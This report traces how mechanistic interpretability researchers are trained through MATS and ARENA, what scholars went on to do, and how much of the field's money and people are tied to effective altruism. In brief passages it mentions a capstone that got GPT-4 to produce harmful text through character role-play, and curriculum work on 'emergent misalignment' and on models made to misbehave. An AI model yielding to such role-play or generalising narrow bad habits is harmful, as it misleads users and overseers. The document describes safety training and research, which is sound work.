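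The successful applicants moved to Berkeley for 12 weeks in January 2026. Each pair was to write a paper, with an hour and a half of supervision from Nanda each week. He thinks a supervisor mainly contributes judgment about which problem to pick, which experiment would rule out another explanation, and when to give up. This judgment takes years to acquire, but an experienced person can apply it in minutes, so Nanda can supervise several pairs alongside his job at Google DeepMind.

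MATS itself also requires scholars to submit a plan halfway through the program, explaining which danger from AI their project addresses and how the project would help. At the end, they must present their results to other scholars and researchers.

Most then apply for an extension to finish the paper. In the spring of 2024, 50 scholars applied and 36 got in. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan, and whether the scholar had found a grant, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. A grantmaker from the Long-Term Future Fund held a workshop for scholars on how the fund makes decisions, and many scholars reused parts of their research plans in their grant applications. MATS has since begun to arrange the money itself, at $7,680 a month for living costs and $8,000 for computing in 2026. According to MATS, about three-quarters of all scholars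 now stay on for 6 to 12 months.

Nearly half of the 36 worked in London, about as many worked remotely, and only four stayed in Berkeley. One reason is visa rules, which allow many foreigners to do independent research in Britain for six months but usually allow them to visit the United States for only three.

Nanda says all his recent scholars have published a paper as joint first authors at one of the three main machine-learning conferences. The last step is getting a job, and Arthur Conmy is the best-known example. Conmy had already co-written Redwood's indirect-object paper when he came to work with Nanda. He now leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind and has his own MATS stream. For summer 2026, he offered to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda had no room for.

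Conmy was not a newcomer, but many of the others were. Five of the eight scholars Nanda supervised in the summer of 2025 had done little or no mechanistic interpretability before.

### What the scholars published

The most influential paper that MATS lists under summer 2023 is by Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, including the mentor Lee Sharkey. They trained sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations and found features that were easier to interpret, by an automated measure, than directions found by other methods. They also located the features responsible for the model's answers on the indirect-object task more precisely than earlier methods could. The paper came out a few weeks before Anthropic's first study of the same technique on a language model. By August 2026 it had 1,062 citations, according to MATS's *Summer 2023*.

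Cody Rushing, another scholar in that cohort, worked with Nanda for a few months to follow up Redwood's discovery that backup attention heads take over when the main ones are switched off. They found that models from several families compensate in this way on ordinary text, but only partially and quite unpredictably.

Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth and their co-authors studied how language models represent whether a text is positive or negative. They found a single direction in the activations that carried most of this information. When they removed it, a model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone, because the model stores a summary of the preceding text's sentiment at punctuation marks.

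These projects could be done without a commercial laboratory's computers, but they needed someone who knew which questions were open, which a beginner working alone is least likely to know.

### Stipend, office and reference

The MATS stipend lets people leave a job or a course for a few months. In the winter of 2023–24 it was $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, down from $40 an hour the summer before. Staff had asked former scholars for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35 percent said they would have come without one. By paying less, MATS could admit about 18 more people.

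Rocket and colleagues recognized a weakness in this evidence. People who stayed away because the stipend was too low never became scholars, so MATS could not ask them. Funding was also short during Nanda's training month that winter, when 24 trainees were paid and 15 others took part without a stipend. MATS has since increased its support. For winter 2027, it offers $6,400 a month, along with housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects.

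The MATS office puts scholars near people who might work with or hire them. In the summer of 2023 it was next door to Constellation, the shared office that Redwood had run, so mentors and speakers could walk over. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt were among those who gave seminars. The following winter MATS moved to Lighthaven, a converted inn in Berkeley. By then its leaders had helped found a London office where many scholars spend their extension. The median scholar that winter made five professional connections and met five possible collaborators.

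A mentor's reference may help a newcomer more than either. Hiring someone with no publications is risky, but a mentor who works at a laboratory has watched the scholar do research for up to about six months. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors thought 41 percent of the 56 scholars they assessed could get an offer from a laboratory's safety team.

Former scholars also value the contacts and credentials. When MATS surveyed them in the third quarter of 2025 about how the program had helped, they mentioned greater skill most often (32 times), but they also mentioned a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and the mentor's reference (21).

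### How much of MATS was interpretability?

About a fifth of the final projects in the summer of 2023 were on mechanistic interpretability. The next winter, 52 percent of the scholars' presentations featured interpretability. The real increase was smaller than the difference between these figures, because the second figure covers all kinds of interpretability and may include talks that were mainly about something else. MATS classified 44 percent of that winter's research as interpretability, which was still by far the largest subject.

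MATS's staff thought this was too much. They estimated that technical AI safety had about 500 researchers, so a program with 60 places could unintentionally change what the field worked on. For summer 2024, they planned to reduce interpretability's share to 35 percent and increase the share for research on overseeing and controlling AI systems from 17 to 27 percent. They planned this even though interpretability was still the most popular subject among the 1,331 people who had applied for the next two programs and among the 54 prospective mentors.

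If MATS kept to its plan, it trained slightly more interpretability researchers in the summer of 2024 than in the winter before, even though they made up a smaller share of the program. Forty-four percent of the winter's 63 scholars is about 28, and 35 percent of the summer's 90 is about 32.

MATS's pages on its 2025 and 2026 cohorts do not give interpretability's share of the program. MATS now divides its streams into seven tracks, such as theory, biosecurity, and policy and governance, and has no track for interpretability. Even a count of interpretability streams would be debatable, because Nanda's now includes projects in which researchers only read a model's written reasoning, as his interests have moved towards practical uses. Interpretability's share has probably kept falling, because several of the newer tracks have little to do with the inside of a network. Less than a third seems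 a reasonable guess for 2026.

### What became of the scholars?

By Nanda's count in August 2025, he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier laboratories, and two led research teams at the British government's AI Security Institute. The seven were 14 percent of the 50, but some of the 50 had not yet finished, and the seven do not include people who went to universities or nonprofits or do other safety research at the laboratories. MATS has since put the number of scholars he has worked with at about 60.

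Nanda's notice was meant to attract applicants, and he chose which successes to mention. MATS followed up more systematically, contacting all 36 participants in the spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended. Of the eighteen who responded, eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four did some related work, and three were unemployed. Many had wanted to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded.

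People who are doing well tend to be easier to find and more willing to answer such a survey. Among those who answered, 61 percent worked full-time on AI safety. The true figure could be anywhere from 31 percent, if none of the 18 who did not answer worked full-time on AI safety, to 81 percent, if all of them did. It is more likely to be in the lower half of that range if those who did not answer were doing worse.

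The 2025 survey was larger but has the same problem. It drew 123 responses from members of all the cohorts up to that summer. The five cohorts of known size had about 342 members, so at most 36 percent responded. According to the unsigned analysis, which covers 106 of the responses, the sample favours engaged and successful alumni.

Its employment figures are hard to believe. They imply that about 81 percent of the 106 worked at frontier laboratories, including all four from the spring 2024 extension. The earlier follow-up had found only one person from that extension at such a company. A few may have changed jobs since then, but more likely the column counts something other than current employers. The figures deserve little weight until someone signs and explains them.

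MATS says 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded a still-active startup in the field. If these percentages also cover only people who replied, they are too high for the same reason.

### Would they have done well anyway?

MATS picks people who are already likely to do well, so even a perfect survey would not show how much of this success was due to the program. In the winter of 2023–24, 40 percent of those accepted had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15 percent of applicants. Nanda goes further by choosing the people who did the best interpretability research in his sprint, and they would probably have written good papers elsewhere.

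MATS also asked that winter's scholars what they would have been doing without it. Twenty-four percent said they would have done alignment research on their own and 13 percent with another mentor, so up to 37 percent would have been in the field anyway. Another 21 percent said they would have done unrelated work at a technology company. These answers were guesses by people who had just been accepted, but they suggest that MATS brought some scholars in from outside the field, while others mainly gained a supervisor and several months of pay.

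The best evidence would come from comparing scholars who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed. Nanda's sprint is nearly ideal for this, since everyone has the same two weeks and he judges the results himself. But he also helps people he turns down. In the round for summer 2025, he helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers, and five others found a different mentor at MATS. The comparison would therefore show the value of the months in Berkeley but miss much of the stream's overall effect.

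Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS scholar who runs Apollo Research, has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

MATS quotes him in a call for applications, which is unlikely to feature people who gained little. The program probably had a small effect on scholars like Conmy, who already had strong papers, and the largest effect on talented people without a supervisor, who might otherwise have taken years to learn which problems were worth working on.

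### Where did the scholars come from?

MATS recruited its first scholars from effective altruism courses. In 2021, mentors from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by the student group EA Cambridge, recommended people for the program. In 2022, SERI wanted applicants to know as much about alignment as someone who had completed the course, and it advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum. MATS therefore meets the recruitment test for an EA link in its early years, as well as the money test.

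No published survey seems to report how many later MATS scholars took part in effective altruism or how they heard of the program. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS still preferred applicants with the equivalent of a course in AI safety, and the program included a workshop on preparing for EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference.

Mentors rated how committed that winter's scholars were to reducing the risks from AI. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85 percent of scholars scored at least 6. A 5 meant that a scholar was partly motivated by the cause but might drop it if it became too inconvenient. These ratings show that MATS selected people who shared its concerns, but many researchers share them without belonging to effective altruism.

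In the summer of 2023, 13 percent of MATS scholars had a doctorate and another 10 percent were working on one. The next winter, 28 percent had a doctorate or were working on one, and almost half of all scholars were students. Nanda's scholars have ranged from undergraduates to professors. MATS has taken in people who might have entered research through a university, as well as software engineers and others who probably would not have.

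MATS has also begun to recruit more widely. It no longer requires experience in AI safety, and it advertised its autumn 2026 program on Corpora, a mailing list for linguists who study large collections of text.

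## What does the ARENA course teach, and how far has it spread?

MATS expects newcomers to do research within weeks, so they need to know the engineering when they arrive. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London, teaches it to about 30 people at a time. Its exercises are free online, and many more people have used them there than have attended the bootcamp.

### From MLAB to ARENA

ARENA grew out of MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp that Redwood Research ran in Berkeley in January and August 2022. According to Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, the 28 participants in the first run wrote well-known image and language models from scratch in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. They also learned to split training across several processors and tried some interpretability techniques on the models they had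 built. They worked in pairs for about eight hours a day.

Buck Shlegeris wanted people to build many small things before they read or reproduced whole papers, because they would find out much faster whether they had understood something. MLAB's main curriculum had little about alignment as such, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris thought alignment research on these systems took the same skills as understanding them for any other purpose, and that interpretability was a good way to learn those skills. Redwood Research hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run. For the second, it strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or in other parts of effective altruism. Redwood has no plans for a third run and shares the curriculum only on request.

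Callum McDougall took part in the second MLAB, quit his job to work on alignment, and founded ARENA. Its first run had five full-time participants. For the second run, in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall combined material from MLAB with a deep-learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher. They devoted eight days to interpretability, with exercises that drew heavily on Neel Nanda's open-source material.

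McDougall also reintroduced whole papers to the curriculum. According to ARENA's account of its methods, he reproduces a paper himself, notes which ideas he needed for each piece of code, and writes exercises that each test one idea. Students therefore reproduce published research, but in steps about as small as MLAB's.

A new team led by Chloe Li took over for the fourth run in 2024 and added a week on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. James Hindmarch and Joly Scriven have run the program since 2025 and use part of the last week for career advice. McDougall now works at Google DeepMind but still teaches on the course and writes material for it.

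### The five weeks

The first week, on fundamentals, is optional. Participants train image classifiers and write their own version of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust a network's weights. The second week covers transformers and interpretability.

The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Participants start with simple games and go on to the methods companies use to train language models on human feedback. In the evaluations week, they decide which dangers are worth testing for, write multiple-choice questions with a language model's help, and build agents. They run their tests with Inspect, a library from Britain's AI Security Institute. The course ends with a capstone research project that lasts about a week.

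O'Rourke and McDougall named four capstone projects from 2023 as especially impressive, and three of them studied the internals of models. In one of the three, a group helped by Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on Redwood's indirect-object paper, traced how information moves through a language model as it processes a long prompt. In the fourth project, a group got GPT-4 and other chatbots to produce harmful text by having them play a character.

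The online curriculum also has a chapter called Alignment Science, which McDougall wrote in 2026. Its five sets of exercises cover subjects such as models' written reasoning and "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit behaves badly in general.

### From a blank file to a sparse autoencoder

Students begin the interpretability week by writing the layers of GPT-2, a transformer, in PyTorch. They load the weights OpenAI published and check that their copy works. They also train a small model of their own and learn to generate text from it. According to ARENA, one participant in 2026 felt this had taught "months of work in just a few hours".

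Next, students look for induction heads, following the paper by Olsson and colleagues. They use TransformerLens, a library Nanda created, which lets a researcher read or replace any activation while a model runs. They give a small model a block of random tokens twice in a row. If the block has 50 tokens, an induction head in the second copy should attend 49 positions back, to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. Students measure how strongly each head attends to that position, then switch heads off to see whether the model gets worse at predicting the second copy. They also study the weights to see how one head feeds another, as Elhage and colleagues did in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

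The circuit exercise reproduces the paper by Wang and colleagues on indirect object identification, again with TransformerLens. Students patch activations and then single paths in GPT-2 small until they find the main groups of heads that pick the right name. In its call for the autumn 2026 run, ARENA still used this exercise as its sample of the course, and suggested that a capstone could apply the same method to other circuits or improve the method. ARENA's lists of topics do not include causal scrubbing, the test on which Redwood's explanations did badly. Students who know only the exercise may well trust such circuits more than Redwood does.

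To learn about sparse autoencoders, students first rebuild the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which stores more features than it has dimensions. They train an autoencoder to recover those features, and can check the result because they chose the features themselves. They then use the SAELens library to load ready-made autoencoders for real language models, whose true features are unknown. This part follows Anthropic's work from *Towards Monosemanticity* onwards.

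Other exercises teach students to train linear probes, including probes for truthfulness, and to push activations in a chosen direction while the model generates text. In 2026 ARENA added attribution graphs, Anthropic's way of connecting features into circuits, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. ARENA now puts probes and autoencoders before circuits in the chapter, but students who have built a transformer can go straight to any of the new exercises.

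Someone who learns interpretability this way will probably think of it as choosing a narrow behaviour in a fairly small model, changing activations to find the parts responsible, and looking for features with an autoencoder. The course also draws largely on a small circle of people. Most of the papers come from Anthropic and Redwood, the main library comes from Nanda, and in January 2026 all three guest speakers for the interpretability week worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

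### Did interpretability lose ground?

ARENA's length and size have changed several times since 2023. The participant figure for 2.0 is the number of people who answered its final survey, and the figure for 8.0 leaves out one person who dropped out.

| Run | Dates | Weeks | Participants | Evaluations week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | May–June 2023 | 6 | 16 | No |
| 3.0 | January–February 2024 | 4 | 11 | No |
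| 4.0 | September–October 2024 | 5 | 33 | Yes |
| 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 5 | 28 | Yes |
| 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 5 | 27 | Yes |
| 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 5 | 29 | Yes |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 5 | 26 | Yes |
| 9.0 (announced) | October–November 2026 | 5 | about 30 | Yes |

In ARENA 2.0, interpretability took up 8 of the 24 days before the capstones. O'Rourke and McDougall thought this was too much and wanted a more balanced course. They saw why the subject suited beginners, who can start on one of its many open problems without much background or computing power. But they thought it was so popular with new researchers partly because programs like theirs had produced so much material on it.

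By ARENA 4.0, interpretability took up one of the four weeks before the capstones. Since ARENA 2.0, the course had cut three days of interpretability, two days of reinforcement learning, and a four-day chapter on training large models. It now spent five days on evaluations, which ARENA said it added because they had become crucial to AI safety and it knew of no good teaching material on them.

Interpretability's share of the course shrank only between 2023 and 2024. Every run from 4.0 to 8.0 spent one week each on interpretability, evaluations and reinforcement learning.

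Participants mostly like the interpretability material. According to ARENA, it was the favourite part of the course for 15 of the 29 people in ARENA 7.0 and for 9 of the 26 in 8.0, where only one person chose evaluations. Some of those who found 6.0 too short wanted two weeks of interpretability. One participant in 8.0 asked whether ARENA should teach less of it, given the industry's shifting priorities.

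Interpretability takes up a larger share of the online material than of the timetable. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, counts 12 sets of exercises in the interpretability chapter, compared with 5 each for reinforcement learning and evaluations. People studying alone can spend as long as they like on those 12 sets, but in London some participants in ARENA 8.0 got through only about half of the material planned for the week.

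The content of the week is also changing. For 9.0, ARENA told applicants that the week would include work closer to "alignment science" than to interpretability, such as studying models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. The announcement lists steering, probes and "pragmatic interpretability" but not sparse autoencoders, which were on the list for 8.0. It mentions superposition only among the optional exercises that follow the core ones. These changes fit the move towards practical methods that Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had also favoured, though the new list may just be shorter.

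### What participants thought they had learned

Since ARENA 5.0, the course has asked participants to rate their ability in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), both on arrival and on the last day. It also asks how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The table shows the averages.

| Run | Interpretability | Evaluations | Weeks needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
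| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 9.4 |
| 8.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9.6 |

The estimates in the last column cover the four weeks before the capstone, so participants in 5.0 thought the course had saved them a little over five weeks. The estimate for 4.0, which had no pre-course ratings for comparison, was 10.2 weeks.

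These ratings measure confidence, not skill. In ARENA 5.0, confidence rose more in evaluations than in interpretability, even though evaluations was apparently the easier subject. According to ARENA, participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.1 weeks for interpretability.

The wording of the question also matters. When ARENA asked the same people how confident they were in identifying circuits, their average rating rose from 4.0 to 8.0. They had just spent a week practising this, so they could reasonably feel able to do it again and still rate themselves well below an expert in the whole field.

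The ratings are also hard to compare because learning changes how people use the scale. Someone might rate themselves 4 at the start and 6 at the end, but then realize they should have said 2 at the start, so their real gain was four points rather than the recorded two. ARENA acknowledged that some participants in 6.0 reported something like this, so at the end of 7.0 it asked people how accurate their first ratings had been. Similar numbers said they had overrated themselves, underrated themselves, or got it right, so the errors may roughly cancel out in the average. In 8.0, most thought their first ratings had been about right, and the rest were more likely to say they had rated themselves too low.

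That check still relies on participants' judgment of themselves, given at the end of a free course they generally enjoyed. After ARENA 2.0, the organizers wanted to test what people had learned directly, but the later reports still rely mainly on the surveys. A short practical test on the first and last days, in which participants look for a few circuits in an unfamiliar model, would be far more informative.

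The estimates of time saved have a different weakness. They assume that people would have finished the course on their own. One participant in ARENA 8.0 doubted that it had taught the material much faster than self-study, and said its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. Without ARENA, people like this would probably have done a few exercises and moved on to something else, rather than studying for ten weeks.

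### Jobs on the last day

At the end of ARENA 4.0, four of the 33 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, and another 24 were applying or planning to. One reader asked whether the result justified the cost, and another pointed to Open Philanthropy's grant of £245,895, or about £7,450 per participant if it paid for that run alone. ARENA replied that its program was cheap compared with similar ones because it covers travel and living costs but pays no stipends.

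Later runs show that the number of participants who finish with offers is a poor measure of the course's effect. Eight of the 28 people in ARENA 5.0 had an offer of a job or a doctoral place at the end, but most of the eight had it before they arrived. In 8.0, six of the 26 had jobs waiting, all secured before the course began. Some people evidently take ARENA to prepare for a job they already have.

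A count on the last day also misses most of the jobs that ARENA might lead to, since few people can complete a hiring process during five weeks of full-time study. Six other participants in ARENA 8.0 were still in hiring processes when the course ended, two of them as a direct result of attending. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants again after six months, which is the right way to measure this, but the later reports still count outcomes on the last day. ARENA advertises that former participants have joined MATS, Apollo Research, METR and the AI Security Institute, but doesn't give numbers.

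Participants' intentions can also change after the course. Some months after ARENA 2.0, one participant wrote that he might well take a job making AI systems more capable, because he had struggled to find funding for alignment work. The skills ARENA teaches are useful for either kind of job, so it tries to select people who are likely to choose safety. It advertises on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism, and in channels for people already interested in AI safety. Eight of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety work or fellowships. A high proportion of such a group would probably apply for safety jobs even without the five-week course.

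### The people who never went to London

About 175 people attended ARENA's first eight runs. By late 2023, the website with the free exercises had received over 2,800 unique visitors, and more than 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying them. By May 2026, the course's code had 1,102 stars on GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *ARENA_3.0*. Visitor and star counts don't show how many people did the exercises. The number who worked through the interpretability chapter could be from a few hundred to a few thousand.

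ARENA's material has probably had more influence through other programs. Nanda's MATS trainees used it heavily in 2023, and six of the 15 named it among the three resources that helped them most. That year, the organizers of ML4Good, another bootcamp, asked to use parts of it, as did people planning an interpretability program in Southeast Asia.

Several local courses have since adopted it:

- In Finland, 12 people studied ARENA's curriculum remotely for five weeks and then met for a week of research. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* names Effective Altruism Finland as one of the organizers.
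- In Oxford, students and visitors spent two weeks in the summer of 2025 building a small GPT-2, learning interpretability techniques and reproducing papers, partly with ARENA's exercises (OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*).
- In New York, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative scheduled a three-week course for July 2026 that used ARENA's curriculum and concentrated on interpretability and reinforcement learning. It appears in the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*, a list of events.

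The Oxford and New York courses are shorter than ARENA's London course but still teach interpretability, so the subject probably takes up a larger share of their time.

Others organize their own study. A programmer's web page, *ARENA*, describes a group that worked through the course together. *ARENA in 12 weeks* offers a part-time version for people who can write Python but have never trained a neural network. Participants read an explanation during the week, then meet in groups of two or three for three to four hours to work on the official exercises. They have no teaching assistants, so the guide tells anyone who is stuck to read the solution and then redo the exercise without looking at it.

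## How many of the field's people and how much of its money are tied to effective altruism?

Nobody has taken a census of mechanistic interpretability, which has no membership list and which many people work on part-time. Partial counts of jobs, papers and workshops exist, and anyone can classify a large review's authors by hand. The share tied to effective altruism can range from 4 percent to about 80 percent, depending on whom one counts and what one accepts as a tie.

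### Jobs and papers

The closest thing to a headcount is a September 2025 estimate of about 620 full-time staff at organizations that work on technical AI safety. Of these, 122, or a fifth, were at the ten organizations that worked mainly on interpretability.

| Organizations | Staff |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire, Tilde and Guide Labs, all start-up companies | 38 |
| Transluce, Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research | 27 |
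| David Bau's lab at Northeastern and Max Tegmark's group at MIT | 17 |

Timaeus and Decode Research, which runs a public website for browsing the features inside models, have been funded mainly by EA-linked grants. They employ 8 percent of the 122 people, or 22 percent if Transluce and Simplex are included. Counting every organization with any EA-linked grant or investor adds Bau's lab, Anthropic, and Goodfire, in which Anthropic owns shares, and raises the figure to at least 75 percent. If Anthropic's early investors no longer make it EA-linked, both it and Goodfire drop out and the figure falls to 18 percent.

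The headcount is uncertain. The compiler found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed their size from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The 122 do not include Neel Nanda's team, because Google DeepMind's safety staff are listed under a miscellaneous heading. They also leave out Yonatan Belinkov's lab in Israel and Christopher Potts's at Stanford. A search that starts from AI safety organizations will tend to miss the researchers least likely to have ties to effective altruism, so the percentages are probably too high for the field under the broad technical definition.

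In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development into categories, placing each paper in only one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were on mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest category after improving human feedback, which had 31. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 mechanistic interpretability papers, which conflicts with their total of 19, but its share is about two-thirds with either total. They suggest that Anthropic's interest may owe more to its own values and history than to incentives all three companies share.

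That makes Anthropic dominant among the companies, but Delaney and colleagues did not count universities. They think academia may suit interpretability particularly well, since researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models and can publish the results.

### Who comes to the workshops?

Workshops at the large machine-learning conferences draw people from companies and universities, as well as independent researchers. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, at least under that name, was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), called it a lagging indicator that the field was gaining academic legitimacy.

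ICML (2024) lists 93 accepted papers and seven organizers. Five organizers gave a university as their employer, and the other two were Nanda, of Google DeepMind, and Atticus Geiger, who has his own research group. These affiliations don't show that Lawrence Chan, who appears as a doctoral student at Berkeley, had worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood, or that Nanda had received an Open Philanthropy grant and was mentoring at MATS.

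A second workshop followed in December 2025 at NeurIPS, another of the main conferences. Its organizers again included Nanda and Geiger, along with Martin Wattenberg, who has Open Philanthropy funding for his work at Harvard, and Andy Arditi, a former MATS scholar (NeurIPS, 2025). The same few people do recur as organizers, but organizers tend to be better connected than attendees. More than 600 people attended, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop at ICML in 2026. Even if all of the roughly 60 scholars Nanda has mentored through MATS had attended, they would have been about a tenth of the audience.

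Reviewers for ICML (2026) selected 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals the year before. The third interpretability workshop was one of the 44, which suggests that the subject now has support well outside the circle that first funded it.

The older community of language-processing researchers still holds its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, whose *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025, including a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. As the two communities adopt each other's tools, leaving these researchers out of the count becomes harder to justify, and including them lowers every EA-linked percentage. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) used citations and a survey to measure how much interpretability work matters to language-processing research in general, but citations don't show who paid for a paper.

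Even an academic workshop can have mixed sources of funding. *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* is a funding proposal for a workshop at CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference. Its organizers posted it on Manifund, a platform that many effective altruists use.

The most useful workshop statistic would be the share of accepted papers with an author who had been a MATS scholar or held an EA-linked grant. Nobody seems to have published it, although the papers and many of the grants are public.

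### One author list in full

The review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, first released in January 2025, has 29 authors from every part of the field, which makes them a convenient sample. Six list Apollo Research as their affiliation, three Anthropic, three MIT, two Google DeepMind and two Northeastern. Each of the other 13 is the only author from their organization.

Under the strict rule, an author counts as EA-linked only if their employer depended mainly on EA-linked grants. Under the wide rule, any EA-linked investment, grant or training received by the author or their employer is enough. For university authors, "employer" means their own lab, because otherwise Open Philanthropy's support for economic research at MIT would make every computer scientist there EA-linked under the wide rule.

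| Listed employer | Authors | Strict | Wide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 6 | Yes | Yes | Began under Rethink Priorities, an effective-altruist research group, with Open Philanthropy as a main funder |
| FAR AI | 1 | Yes | Yes | Repeated Open Philanthropy grants |
| MATS | 1 | Yes | Yes | Open Philanthropy grants for most cohorts |
| Timaeus | 1 | Yes | Yes | Open Philanthropy grant for operating expenses |
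| Decode Research | 1 | Yes | Yes | Long-Term Future Fund grant for its feature website |
| Geiger's group, Pr(Ai)²R | 1 | Yes | Yes | $737,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| Anthropic | 3 | No | Yes | Investors of 2021 and 2022 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | No | Yes | Personal grants to Nanda and Arthur Conmy |
| Northeastern | 2 | No | Yes | Open Philanthropy grants, but a larger federal award |
| METR | 1 | No | Yes | Grew out of a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had supported |
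| EleutherAI | 1 | No | Yes | Open Philanthropy grant for one team, other sponsors for the rest |
| Leap Labs | 1 | No | Yes | Open Philanthropy grant, and a founder who had been a MATS scholar |
| Harvard | 1 | No | Yes | Open Philanthropy grant to Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas |
| Goodfire | 1 | No | From April 2025 | Anthropic bought shares |
| MIT | 3 | No | No | No qualifying grant or training known |
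| Tel Aviv, Melbourne, and King's and Imperial in London | 3 | No | No | No qualifying grant or training known |

Under the strict rule, 11 of the 29 (38 percent) count. Under the wide rule, 22 (76 percent) count as of January 2025, and 23 as of September 2025, when the review appeared in a journal and Goodfire qualified.

Some of these decisions are debatable. Apollo accounts for more than half of the strict group, but it also earned money by testing AI models for companies. If that income had exceeded its grants, the strict figure would have been 17 percent. METR's largest known gift by then was about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organization TED, so METR does not seem to have depended on effective altruists. Including METR, EleutherAI and Leap Labs would bring the strict group to 14 members, or 48 percent.

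Counting personal ties would also raise the wide figure. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn, and Daniel Murfet at Melbourne works closely with Timaeus. Neither tie is a grant, an investment or a training place, so the rule doesn't count them. Including Tegmark and Murfet would bring the figure to 25 of 29, or 86 percent, but it would be hard to find anyone in AI safety research whom such a broad rule would leave out.

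Affiliations also go out of date. The journal version lists the same employers as the first version, although Lee Sharkey had by then moved from Apollo to Goodfire and would no longer count under the strict rule. At least one of the three Anthropic authors did their share of the work before joining the company, according to a footnote.

Training programs measure their contribution differently. MATS lists the whole review among its publications because one author, Joseph Miller, was a MATS fellow. If only authors with a MATS affiliation are counted, the program's share is 1 in 29, or 3 percent. At least three others, Conmy, Bilal Chughtai and Jessica Rumbelow, had also been MATS scholars, and including them raises the share to at least 14 percent. A program can therefore correctly claim to have contributed to many papers, but that number is little evidence of how much of the work its people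 did.

And if one classifies the review by who commissioned it, the EA-linked share is zero, since the sponsor was Schmidt Sciences.

### The survey of November 2026

The survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, and 19 of them list a university or public research institute as their first affiliation. Seven of those 19 are at Oxford. Five others list only Martian, a company that sells a service that chooses a language model to answer each request. Fazl Barez, who led the survey, lists both Oxford and Martian.

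If we go by first affiliation, only one of the 27 authors (4 percent) counts under the strict rule. Damiano Fornasiere works at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio set up in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. Its first backers included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, but how much each gave is not public, so even this case is uncertain. Bengio lists LawZero as his second affiliation, and including him raises the share to 7 percent.

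The wide rule adds three people. Stella Biderman is at EleutherAI, Belinda Li lists Anthropic as well as MIT, and Adi Simhi belongs to Belinkov's group at the Technion, which received one of Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards. That brings the total to five of 27, or 19 percent. Oxford is the main uncertainty, because an affiliation doesn't show who pays a researcher's salary. If EA-linked grants supported all seven authors there, the figure would rise to 44 percent.

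| | Open problems, January 2025 | Survey, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 29 | 27 |
| Strict rule | 38% | 4% |
| Wide rule | 79% (with Goodfire) | 19% |
| Strict rule, without the lead author's colleagues | 22% | 7% |
| Wide rule, without the lead author's colleagues | 74% | 33% |

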